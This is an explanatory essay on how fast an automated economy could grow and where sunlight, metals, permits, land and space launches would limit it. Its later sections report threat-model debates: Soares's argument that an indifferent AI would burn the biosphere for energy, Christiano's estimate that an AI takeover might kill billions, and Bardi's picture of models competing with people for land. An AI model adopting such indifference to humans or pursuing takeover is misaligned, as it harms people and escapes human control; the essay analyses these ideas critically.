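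The electricity industry in the solar version of the economy has a payback time of 1.6 years, so growth can't exceed 0.64 a year however fast the other industries are. Machine-tool makers, by comparison, can reproduce their own capital in about a month. The actual maximum is only 0.48 a year because other industries take up output too.

Storage would slow growth further. An earlier estimate in the same series, based on 2023 equipment prices, gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year for solar power alone and 0.37 with four hours of batteries. A commenter on the series objected that four hours is far too little to supply power through the night, and Binder agreed.

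### A power system that lasts one year

Binder concludes that existing production methods can't push growth much beyond 2 a year. To find out how much faster growth might be with new technology, he worked with Anthropic's model Claude to design the fastest-reproducing solar power system he thought engineers could build after decades of progress.

Most of the material in a present-day panel is there to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors, so he designs for one year. The result resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over fields. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, sit inside thin polymer films, and steel staples hold the sheet to the ground. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it delivers 40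 watts on average:

4.1 × 10⁶ J ÷ 40 W ≈ 10⁵ s, or 1.2 days.

The panel alone thus repays its energy in little more than a day. But the power also has to reach factories and last through the night. For a site 1,000 km from its users, the cables, converters and transmission lines take 0.57 MJ for each watt delivered. Batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron take another 0.17. The panels come to 0.15, including extra ones to make up for losses along the way, and the total is about 0.90 MJ per watt:

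0.90 × 10⁶ J/W ≈ 9 × 10⁵ s, or 10.4 days.

The payback time depends more on the distance between the panels and the factories than on anything else. It is 28 days with 3,000 km power lines and about four days with factories next to the panels.

The next step adds the factories. An aluminium smelter takes energy to build, and normally it spreads that energy over decades of production. In a fast-growing economy most smelters are only weeks old, so each tonne of aluminium has to carry more of the cost. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate:

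T = 10.4 days + g × 154 days².

Since g can't exceed 1/T, the two conditions together give g ≈ 0.054 a day and T ≈ 19 days, so the system doubles every 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days after allowing for the time materials spend in furnaces and on lorries, and the weeks it takes to build and warm up factories. Either longer transport delays or the use of today's heavier factories could push it to about a month.

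Parts of the design are unproven. The battery's catalyst would have to work for a year, but researchers have shown it working for only a few hundred hours. Nobody yet makes two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale.

A more basic limitation is that the 16-day doubling time applies only to power. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer and more complicated supply chains, and Binder accepts that they might well be slower. With today's methods, even if energy were free, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. At 1.5 a year, the 8.2 doublings from 20 TW to 6 PW would take almost four years. Finishing in four months would require the rest of industry to become about ten times faster.

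### Would the metals run out?

Binder does not expect geology to limit the supply of iron or aluminium, because their ores are so plentiful. The rarer materials in his solar power system are a bigger problem. The table compares the amount of each that the system would use with reserves and resources. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably work today, while resources also include known or likely deposits that are too poor or too costly to mine.

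| Material | For 6 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves | Resources | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 18 | 0.19 at most | not given | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 74 | 6.0 | not given | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3,200 TW |

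According to Binder, caesium and iodine run short around 100 TW, tin near 1 PW, and copper only once panels cover most of the land. The caesium and iodine shortages are probably the easiest to solve, because seawater contains plenty of iodine and some perovskites need no caesium.

The summary is too optimistic about copper. On these figures, the reserves would run out before panels covered a fifth of the land, and the listed resources well before they covered a third. There is enough copper to cover all the land only if miners can also find and extract the deposits that geologists believe exist but have not discovered. Binder puts the total including those deposits at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Nickel reserves would run out even sooner, though nodules on the Pacific floor contain roughly twice as much nickel as the reserves on land.

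Poorer ores need more digging and crushing, and for copper the energy needed may jump sharply below a concentration of about 0.1%. Richer ores hold copper in separate mineral grains that miners can sift out, but below that level its atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness, but an aluminium cable thick enough to match copper's conductance weighs half as much.

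A system that lasts only a year would also have to recycle its materials almost perfectly. If it lost 1% of its copper at each replacement, it would need 53 million tonnes of new copper a year, more than twice what the world mines now. A slower-growing economy could avoid much of this demand by building longer-lasting panels, so materials limit how fast the economy can grow more than how large it can eventually become.

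### How many robots could Earth support?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect industrial growth to speed up before robots are good enough to replace human workers, as AI systems begin directing those workers. Better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots that build robots would come next, and eventually molecular-scale machines.

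They estimate the first robot doublings in two ways. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (printed as billions in the note), which suggests a doubling in two years, or less with better management. The second method compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the wages it would save, and also gives about a year after allowing for bottlenecks. The agreement with Binder's estimate is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because he and a colleague suggested the first method.

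The note then works out how many robots Earth could power. Like Shulman, it allows 5% of the sunlight, here rounded up to 10 PW, and 100 watts per robot:

10¹⁶ W ÷ 100 W = 10¹⁴ robots.

That is about 12,000 robots for every person alive, or one for every 1.5 square metres of land. Running them all would leave no power for factories or data centres. Binder also assumes a working robot draws about a kilowatt, which would cut the number to 10¹³.

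Materials might also limit the number of robots, although Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to do so first. If each robot weighed 70 kg and was half steel, 10¹⁴ robots would contain 3,500 billion tonnes of steel, over 13 times the iron resources in the table. The note's answer is that human bodies do similar work and consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, which are abundant. Physics therefore allows robots made mostly of these elements, but nobody knows how to make one.

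Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so reaching 10¹⁴ would take 30 doublings. At one a year that is 30 years. But products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them, and cheaper robots can reproduce faster. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it took three, the total time would be

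3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) ≈ 6 years.

With five, it would be about 10 years. The later doublings in these calculations take just hours or days, but a minimum of 16 days per doubling would only lengthen the six years to six and a half.

Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that complicated things can double quickly. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for economies that double every week.

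The acceleration depends on technology continuing to improve, which some economists doubt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that research productivity is falling sharply, so each advance takes more effort than the last. This would weaken forecasts in which research keeps speeding itself up. The essay partly responds to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough.

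This objection applies to Binder's 16-day power system and to robots that become cheaper every few months, but not to his yearly doubling, which assumes no research.

### Permits and politics

Binder's fastest estimates with existing technology assume that governments take no time at all to approve new buildings. If every new machine and building had to wait for a time τ, the growth rate would fall from g to the value g′ that satisfies

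g′ = g × e^(−g′τ).

A three-year wait for permits would cut the growth rate from 1.15 to 0.37 a year, so the economy would double every 22 months instead of every seven. Faster systems would slow down much more. A solar power system that could double in 13 days would take about eight months, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting. Permits could therefore remove most of the advantage of the extreme designs, but they would not stop growth.

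A government could also ban the robots. Binder doubts that bans would last, because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could start almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would take the factories, and if the whole United States did, China might still allow them. He also notes that a small start would be enough. In a simplified version of his transition model, investors who put 0.1% of national income into automated industry would double the whole economy's output in about twelve years.

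That reply is convincing about starting an industrial explosion but less convincing about reaching the solar limit. The United States has about 6% of the world's land, on which panels could produce roughly 0.4 PW. A country that wanted more would have to put panels on the sea or take its neighbours' land, which those neighbours might resist.

Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes the yearly doubling as robust even to heavy regulation. That is fair for the rules American factories followed in 2017, because the tables already include the cost of following them, but those rules were never applied to a proposal to double the number of factories every year.

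### Chips, and the jobs machines can't do

Chipmaking is a likely place for growth to stall, and the supply of chips is already limiting data centres. A commenter on the series considers chipmaking the main bottleneck because the most advanced chips need a very complex supply chain with long lead times, which more money might not expand quickly.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replies that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build far more chip factories than it needed and accept the delays. He concedes that he has not studied the industry in detail and that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger sector. Another commenter points out that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce, though whether they would be good enough depends on how efficient the AI is. Binder says that computing costs a thousand times higher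 than he assumes could slow growth considerably, but he expects computing costs to fall.

Economists make a more general version of this argument, that the slowest part of a production process limits the rest. Jones and Tonetti studied American productivity from 1950 to 2023 and asked what would have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. They found that 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because better machines helped mainly when they took over more of the work.

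Businesses have historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Based on that rate, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to build slowly before it eventually explodes, with output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without AI. They disagree with Binder much more about how fast automation will happen than about what it would lead to.

A few tasks might remain hard to automate for a long time, but Binder answers that workers from all the other jobs could move into them. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated those tasks too.

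The twentyfold growth from almost complete automation would transform the world economy, but it is only 4.3 doublings and would raise energy use from 20 TW to about 400 TW. Reaching the solar limit of 6 PW would require an economy in which people did no more than one task in 300.

### Who would want so much?

Companies now expand their factories because they expect to sell the output. One commenter on Binder's series asks who would buy a car every other day, and argues that as long as people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as their wants do.

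Higher living standards could easily explain a few doublings of energy use. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which would require about 200 TW if energy use rose in proportion. Another five doublings, to about 6 PW, would have to serve some other purpose. Computing is one candidate, since 6 PW could run 300 trillion brain-equivalents, but there would have to be demand for that much computing.

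Rivalry is another possible reason to keep growing. In reply to the question about cars, a second commenter suggests that owners of automated industry might compete in arms races or try to remake the world to suit an ideology, and that neither has a natural end. The first commenter objects that these are special scenarios, not the normal continuation of an economy. But by Binder's arithmetic, if two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output after two years. Fear of falling behind could therefore still keep both building long after their citizens had enough.

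People might also spend their money on things only other people can provide, such as live music or care. *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026), an essay by Tom Cunningham, argues that this spending would affect how much workers earn but would not stop the output of everything else from doubling every year. Such a shift would also reverse a two-century trend of people giving up local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings.

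Someone also has to pay for the first years, before the new factories have much to sell. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, an economy with AI can settle with either little capital or a great deal. Investors with realistic expectations would not move it from the first state to the second, so the transition requires a period of excessive optimism about AI. If that optimism fades before companies have built enough, the transition fails. Binder's slow first doubling, which takes four years or more, would leave plenty of time for it to fade.

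### Possible growth and likely growth

Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair reading of the method. Input-output tables can show that nothing in present-day factories prevents a yearly doubling once machines do all the work, but they contain no information about whether that will happen or whether people will choose to use machines that way.

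Binder partly agrees. He treats economists' forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation will not happen, and says they may be right. But he thinks those who accept full automation and still expect only a few per cent of extra growth are wrong by a factor of ten, because neither scarce resources nor construction delays can explain so large a difference. The objections about demand and politics don't contradict this, because they concern only how people would use the ability to grow.

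The biggest uncertainty about when machines could use up the sunlight is when their expansion would start. In Binder's view, nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That 20-year gap is longer than the 12 to 16 years the expansion itself might take on solar power. If such AI never arrived and energy use kept growing at 2% a year, the land would last until about 2315.

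## Would machines and living things compete for the same sunlight?

Solar panels covering all the world's land could deliver 6 PW, but no plants would grow beneath them. Machines could harm living things long before they covered that much land, both by blocking light and in other ways. Panels, factories and mines take land, many industries take water, and the heat from a large enough energy system changes the climate. Most plants could tolerate losing some of their light better than any of these other changes.

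### What plants run short of

Life stores about one part in 1,300 of the sunlight Earth intercepts, and in most places extra light would not make it store much more. Plants also need water, warmth, carbon dioxide and minerals, and whichever is scarcest roughly determines how much they grow. A cactus grows slowly in full sun because it lacks water.

NASA Earth Observatory's *Global Garden Gets Greener* describes how a team led by Ramakrishna Nemani used satellite images and climate records to find what limits plant growth. The main limit was lack of water for 40% of the world's vegetation, cold for 33% and lack of sunlight for 27%. These limits can overlap, as in the western United States, where plants face both cold winters and dry summers. Light is scarcest in the cloudy tropics, where clearer skies between 1982 and 1999 helped raise the world's plant growth by about 6%.

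Nemani's map covers only climate, and many plants are short of minerals too. Clamons explains that they need nitrogen to make proteins, and nitrogen and phosphorus to make DNA. *Global meta-analysis shows pervasive phosphorus limitation of aboveground plant production* covers 652 experiments in which plants were given extra phosphorus, which significantly increased growth above ground in 46% of them. According to a global estimate cited in *Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau*, phosphorus is the main shortage on 43% of natural land and nitrogen on 18%. The remaining 39% lacks both, or is only slightly short of either.

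Minerals matter even more at sea. In *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, Browning and Moore (2023) found that plankton most often lack nitrogen in the subtropical gyres, the huge, slowly circulating regions of warm surface water. They usually lack iron where deep water wells up, and often lack both in the waters between.

Plants may still need the light they fail to store. A plant short of water gains little from slightly more light and may lose little from slightly less, but it dies without any light.

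### What happens in the shade

Clouds provide a natural experiment in how plants respond to reduced sunlight. Luo, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *Hydroclimate shapes photosynthetic sensitivity to cloud cover across global terrestrial ecosystems*, compared cloud cover with photosynthesis, using measurements from ground towers and satellites. In humid regions, photosynthesis fell almost as soon as clouds blocked the sun. In dry regions, it tended to rise, usually within a month, because the clouds brought rain.

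Solar panels give shade but no rain, so the result for humid regions is a better guide to their effect. But shade also keeps soil cool and damp, and field trials suggest that in dry places this can matter more than the lost light. Greg Barron-Gafford and colleagues grew vegetables under raised panels in Arizona and reported in 2019 that chiltepin peppers bore three times as much fruit as in the open, and cherry tomatoes twice as much. Jalapeños bore about the same amount but lost 65% less water through their leaves.

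In a cooler climate the benefit depends on the weather. At a trial farm near Lake Constance in Germany, panels cut the light reaching the crops by about 30%. They lowered wheat, potato and celeriac yields by nearly a fifth in 2017, but raised them by 3 to 12% in the hot, dry summer of 2018. In an English solar park, Alona Armstrong and colleagues found that the soil under the panels was up to 5 °C cooler in summer, and that fewer plants and species grew there than in the gaps between the rows.

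Builders usually level a large site before installing a solar farm, which Clamons considers nearly as disruptive to wildlife as houses and car parks. He suggests using land that people have already built on, or combining panels with crops or sheep. Cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, and panels covering a third of it would deliver 0.2 PW, ten times what people use now. However, the Arizona and German trials show only that crops can cope with partial shade. To use the other two-thirds of the light, a machine economy would have to give up the crops.

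### Deserts first

Deserts are the obvious place to start, since they have plenty of sun and few plants. On a broad definition that includes semi-desert and thin grazing land, they cover about a third of the world's land. With average sunlight and commercial panels,

⅓ × 1.49 × 10¹⁴ m² × 184 W/m² × 0.22 ≈ 2 PW.

| Where the panels go | Area they cover (million km²) | Electricity | Multiple of present human energy use |
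|---|---|---|---|
| Built-up land | 1.5 | 0.06 PW | 3 |
| A third of cropland | 5 | 0.2 PW | 10 |
| A tenth of the sea | 36 | 1.5 PW | 70 |
| Deserts and semi-deserts | 50 | 2 PW | 100 |
| All land | 149 | 6 PW | 300 |

Solar farms supplying the 20 TW people use today would cover about half a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Energy use could double six or seven times before solar farms filled the deserts.

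Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist at the University of Florence, made a similar estimate in *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015). He calculated that 10%-efficient panels on a fifth of the Sahara, or 2 million square kilometres, could generate 50 TW. He estimated that using similar fractions of the other major deserts would bring the total to between 500 and 1,000 TW without much effect on farmland. That total looks too high for 10% efficiency. A fifth of all the desert in the table is 10 million square kilometres, which would give 250 TW at the same output per square kilometre. Today's 22%-efficient panels would give 550 TW, just inside his range.

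Solar panels delivering 2 PW in deserts would add about 2.8 PW of heat and warm the planet by almost 5 K. That warming would harm even forests thousands of kilometres from the nearest panel, which would lose no sunlight.

Large solar farms could also shift rainfall. In 2021, Zhengyao Lu and colleagues simulated covering a fifth of the Sahara with panels. In the model, the desert warmed by about 1.5 °C and the world by 0.16 °C, and more rain fell on the Sahara and less on the Amazon. Panels might also reduce the dust that winds carry from the Sahara across the Atlantic. This dust supplies iron to plankton in the ocean and phosphorus to the Amazon forest, and these are the nutrients they are shortest of.

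### Panels on the sea

Solar panels over a tenth of the sea would deliver 1.5 PW of electricity and add only about 0.13 PW of heat. But they would deprive plankton of sunlight, and plankton feed nearly everything else in the open ocean.

How much they would lose depends on how thickly the panels covered the water. Light fades with depth as

I(z) = I₀e^(−kz),

where I₀ is the light at the surface, z is the depth, and k is about 0.04 per metre in the clearest water. Plankton can grow down to roughly the depth where 1% of full sunlight remains, which is ln(100)/0.04 ≈ 115 metres. If panels blocked half the light, evenly spread, that depth would shrink to about 98 metres. Blocking nine-tenths would halve it to 58 metres. So a thin cover might do little harm, particularly in the gyres, where plankton near the surface are short of nitrogen anyway.

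Plankton near the bottom of the lit layer are more vulnerable. They live closest to the nitrogen that rises from deeper water, but they lack light. Even thin shade could therefore reduce growth in the gyres by more than the change in the lit layer's depth suggests.

Nobody has tested the effects of covering the sea with solar panels on a large scale. When researchers at Cornell University covered 70% of some small ponds with panels, the oxygen in the water fell and the ponds gave off about 27% more greenhouse gas. The open ocean is much deeper and better stirred, so it might respond less. But plankton also affect the climate, because some of the carbon they take up sinks with their remains. If panels covered the whole ocean and plankton died out, carbon dioxide would build up in the air.

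Spreading solar panels sparsely over the emptiest seas is probably the least harmful way to get a petawatt or two, for both the climate and living things. It may also be the most expensive, because a mid-ocean array would have to survive storms, salt and seabirds, and engineers have so far floated panels mainly on reservoirs and in sheltered coastal water.

### Who would choose the sites?

A planner could keep the forests while giving up little growth. Setting aside half the land would give up half of the 6 PW, which is one doubling, so an economy that doubled every 1.4 years would reach the limit 1.4 years sooner. But in a market economy nobody plans land use for the whole planet, and land mostly goes to whoever will pay the most for it.

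Machines could displace farms without anyone breaking a law, because their owners could easily outbid farmers for land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person. Farmed, that plot produces a few hundred dollars' worth of crops a year. Covered in solar panels, it would deliver 80 kW, enough to run 4,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each. If each did work worth one cent an hour, together they would earn about $350,000 a year. As farmland disappeared, the price of food would rise. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2017 that people who live on their wages might no longer be able to afford the basics, because demand from machines would raise the price of the resources people need while machine labour drove wages down.

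Machines would not compete with living things for sunlight straight away, because a company has little reason to pay farmland prices while empty desert is for sale. A fast-growing economy would benefit from having its panels close to its factories, to save the energy that goes into long power lines, but it could build the factories in the desert too. Competition for farmland would become serious once the deserts were full, and the panel area would then need only 1.6 more doublings to fill the rest of the land.

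The usual answer is that property rights would protect people. Machines would have to buy the land they wanted, which would make anyone who owned a few hectares very rich. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, compares people with horses. The number of horses dropped sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain are there largely because some people like them. But horses never owned the fields they grazed in, whereas a person with land or shares could live on the income without doing any useful work.

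Food needn't be a problem for people with that income. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If factories could turn even a tenth of their electricity into food, 25 square metres of panels would feed one person, compared with 2,000 square metres of cropland now. People who owned no land or shares and received none of the tax revenue would be in danger, because they would face higher prices and have only their labour to sell. Governments could prevent that by taxing land or machines and paying everyone an income.

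Property rights also need someone to enforce them. One commenter on Soares's post doubts that rivalry between AI systems would protect people, and points out that colonial powers constantly fought one another while taking other people's land. Peoples who had owned their land for centuries lost it because the newcomers didn't recognise their claims and had the force to ignore them.

Wild plants and animals own nothing, so a market protects them only if somebody pays to keep them. Governments protect them by taking land off the market. About 17% of the world's land and 8% of its sea is officially protected, though often loosely. As electricity became more valuable, the pressure to open this land to solar panels would grow.

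Who owns the machines may matter more than any of these rules. If people own them, "machines outbidding people" means some people outbidding others. Most owners would presumably want a planet they could live on, and spreading ownership widely would give more people a say in how it is used. That still wouldn't guarantee much wilderness, since people have already cleared a great deal of forest for farms.

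### Bardi's argument from ecology

Bardi sees competition for land as ecological rather than economic. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Biologists concluded from this that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource, a principle they call competitive exclusion.

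In *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, Bardi applies the principle to AI. Companies copy and adapt the models that perform well and discard the others, so models evolve much as living things do, without needing to want anything. The models that spread will need ever more electricity, and their solar panels will take up land that people need for food. Since Bardi expects machines to be far more efficient, he warns that people could be "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole Earth and nothing biological would survive.

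The argument depends on machines and living things sharing a limiting resource, and for the most part they do not. Cold and a lack of water or minerals limit most plants, while a panel can work without soil or rain. Gause's own later experiments showed that species can coexist if they feed in different places. *Paramecium bursaria* lived alongside one of his original two species because it fed at the bottom of the tube while the other fed higher up. Bardi himself suggests in Resilience's *Five Billion Years of Energy Supply* (2016) that a self-renewing system of panels and factories could spread over dry deserts, mountaintops and polar deserts, where living things can barely grow.

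In his essay on AI, he extends this idea and predicts that machines and people will settle on opposite sides of a boundary. He compares the boundary to the treeline on a mountain, above which grass survives because trees cannot grow tall enough to shade it. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land, including rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north, suits people but not solar panels.

The boundary would be much weaker than a treeline, because trees cannot grow above a treeline but panels still work where sunlight is weaker. The Sahara gets about 250 watts of sunlight per square metre. Singapore, in the wet tropics, gets about 185, which is average for land, and Britain gets about 110. A panel in Britain therefore produces a little under half as much as one in the Sahara. That is a good reason to fill the Sahara first, but if the economy kept doubling, it would soon be worth covering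 Britain too. Bardi accepts that panels could cover such places, and relies on a second argument, that machines would leave them alone because sunlight is better in space.

The other weak step is from evolving to competing. Being copied often does not give a model control over land or power stations. People still choose which models to run and where to build data centres. Bardi replies that this is changing as AI systems increasingly produce training data for other systems and judge their output. That could reduce people's influence over what models are like without giving the models any land. People also still command the world's armed forces, even where they use AI, though Bardi says that AI systems control the military. If they did, force would settle the matter and ecology would be irrelevant.

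Wheat and chickens may be a closer comparison for AI than *Paramecium*. Both have spread across the world because they are useful to people. They haven't displaced us, but the farms for them have displaced a large part of the world's wildlife. AI could also displace wildlife while remaining entirely under human control.

### Would machines burn the biosphere?

Living things also contain energy, and Soares argues that an AI with no concern for them would take it. He says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he cautions that he is quoting the figure from memory and has not checked it for years.

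His figure is nearly right for land. A census by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues in 2018 estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. About 470 billion tonnes of this is on land, mostly in trees, and most of the rest is in microbes deep underground. At 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, the average square metre of land holds

470 × 10¹⁵ g × 39,000 J/g ÷ (1.49 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ J, or 120 MJ.

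A day's sunlight on that square metre of land is 184 W × 86,400 s ≈ 16 MJ, so the living matter there holds nearly eight days' sunlight. The figure falls to about seven days with the slightly lower energy content of dry plant matter used in *Methodology to calculate forest stand level maximum potential productivity*, 18.2 MJ per kilogram. A dense forest holds far more than the average and a desert almost nothing. The claim does not hold at sea, where the living matter under a square metre of ocean holds only about an hour's sunlight.

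For the whole planet, the total is

550 × 10¹⁵ g × 39,000 J/g ≈ 2.1 × 10²² J,

which is about as much energy as the sunlight Earth intercepts in a day and a half. It would run the present human economy for 34 years, but a civilisation using 10 PW for only 25 days. Even these times are generous, since they count the microbes underground and ignore the energy needed to dry wet plants.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere for energy, and would harvest living things as long as they yielded more energy than they took to collect. He doesn't claim that the biosphere is a large source of energy compared with the Sun. Wood easily yields more energy than it takes to collect, so the calculation supports him against the view that machines would leave forests alone because they contain nothing worth having.

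The energy stored in living matter might not matter much to machines. A power station that burned the living matter on an average square metre of ground and turned 40% of the heat into electricity would get about 49 MJ, once. A commercial solar panel on the same spot would produce that much in two weeks and then keep producing. Machines would therefore have a much stronger reason to clear a forest for its land than for its wood.

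Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the energy in the biosphere is negligible. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them, and that keeping Earth livable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year. Because the difference is so small, he argued, even a very slight preference for or against keeping people alive could determine whether the AI spared them. Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that did not care about people at all, and that he thought giving an AI even slight concern for people would be almost as hard as making it care fully.

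Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He considered a ruined climate a more plausible cause than machines burning living things for fuel, and war between AI systems more plausible still. In a war, a few days' lead could decide the winner, so one side might burn a forest for energy rather than wait two weeks for solar panels to supply it.

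## Does the limit hold if industry can move into space?

Almost all of the Sun's light misses the Earth. By the time it has travelled 150 million km, it has spread over a sphere so large that Earth's disc catches only

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6,371 km ÷ (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of it, or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying 174 PW by 2.2 billion gives the Sun's total output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. (Clamons puts the ratio at 10 billion, which is more than four times too high.)

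The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much power as Earth intercepts, a difference of 31 doublings. An economy whose energy use grew by 2.3% a year would take about 930 years to complete them, while one whose energy use doubled every 1.4 years would take 43. Moving industry into space would therefore greatly raise the limit, but fast growth would reach the new one within a human lifetime.

### What a computer gains in orbit

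A panel above the atmosphere that always faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre around the clock, 7.4 times the average on land. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, Google, 2025) puts the advantage at up to eight times. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives three to five times, because it compares orbit with a good site on the ground.

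The usual choice is a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night. If engineers choose the right height and angle, Earth's equatorial bulge rotates the plane of the orbit exactly once a year, so the satellite stays in almost continuous sunlight and needs hardly any batteries. Forethought estimates that on the ground, batteries make up 69% of the cost of a solar supply that has to run day and night with no other backup.

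Computers in orbit would also release their heat outside the atmosphere, and so avoid the limit that waste heat sets on Earth.

### Getting rid of the heat

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away. A computer in orbit can cool itself only by radiating infrared light, and a perfect radiator at 300 kelvin emits

σT⁴ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 459 W/m².

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so a megawatt needs

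10⁶ W ÷ (2 × 459 W/m²) ≈ 1,090 m².

Real radiators need more area because their paint emits only about 92% as much heat as a perfect surface and because they absorb some sunlight and some infrared from Earth. Forethought's formula includes these effects and gives about 1,400 square metres, but it understates the heat absorbed from Earth because it applies white paint's low absorption rate for sunlight to infrared as well. A surface absorbs infrared as well as it emits it, so correcting this raises the area to about 1,500 square metres. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports an industry figure equivalent to 1,200 square metres.

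The radiators would still be less than half the size of the solar array, because generating the same megawatt with 22%-efficient solar panels takes 3,300 square metres.

The weight of the radiators is a bigger uncertainty. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels running warmer could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. One reader points out in a forum discussion of the study, *Will we really put data centers in space*, that a large station would also need coolant pipes about a metre wide, which would be heavy and could disable the whole station if they failed. Small satellites avoid that problem by keeping each radiator close to its chips.

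### The energy and price of a launch

Putting a kilogram into orbit takes energy to lift it and much more to get it up to speed. For a circular orbit at distance r from Earth's centre, the least possible amount is

E = GM/R − GM/2r,

where G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are Earth's mass and radius. At a height of 400 km this is 62.6 − 29.4 ≈ 33 MJ per kilogram. A panel that delivers 100 watts per kilogram repays it in

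3.3 × 10⁷ J ÷ 100 W ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵ s, or about four days.

Rockets need far more energy, since most of their fuel goes into lifting the rest of the fuel. Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, burns about 4,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen to deliver 150 tonnes of cargo, or 30 kg of propellant per kilogram of cargo. A little over a fifth of that propellant is methane, which holds 50 MJ per kilogram, and making the liquid oxygen adds roughly a tenth to the energy. The total is about 360 MJ per kilogram of cargo, eleven times the ideal, and the panel takes six weeks to generate that much.

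Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that one of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites generates 28 kW and weighs 575 kg, which is 49 watts per kilogram for the whole satellite, not just its solar panels. It would take 12 weeks to generate the energy used to launch it and is built to last five years, so energy is no obstacle to going into orbit.

The obstacle is the price of launching, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 per kilogram today. The Google team expects it to fall below $200 by about 2035, because SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Continuing that trend would require launching another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 Starship flights a year for ten years. Google's parent company owns a large stake in SpaceX, and the team acknowledges that forecasts like this are very sensitive to the starting point.

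### Radiation, repairs and distance

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space slowly damage chips and flip individual bits. The Google team tested one of its AI accelerators in a proton beam. Behind shielding, the chip would receive about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years in orbit. Its memory began to show errors at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. Bit flips caused an undetected error about once every 17 rads, which would mean nine a year for each chip. That rate is probably acceptable for answering questions with a trained model, but the effect on training is still unclear.

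Ordinary breakdowns may be more expensive. Technicians can replace a dead chip on Earth, but in orbit it stays dead and its share of the panels and radiators is wasted too. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, so 38% would be dead after five years. The 9% is based on a cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. That is about 17% a year, so the 9% presumably excludes faults in other parts. If those faults also disabled chips in orbit, about 60% of the computing capacity would be lost after five years.

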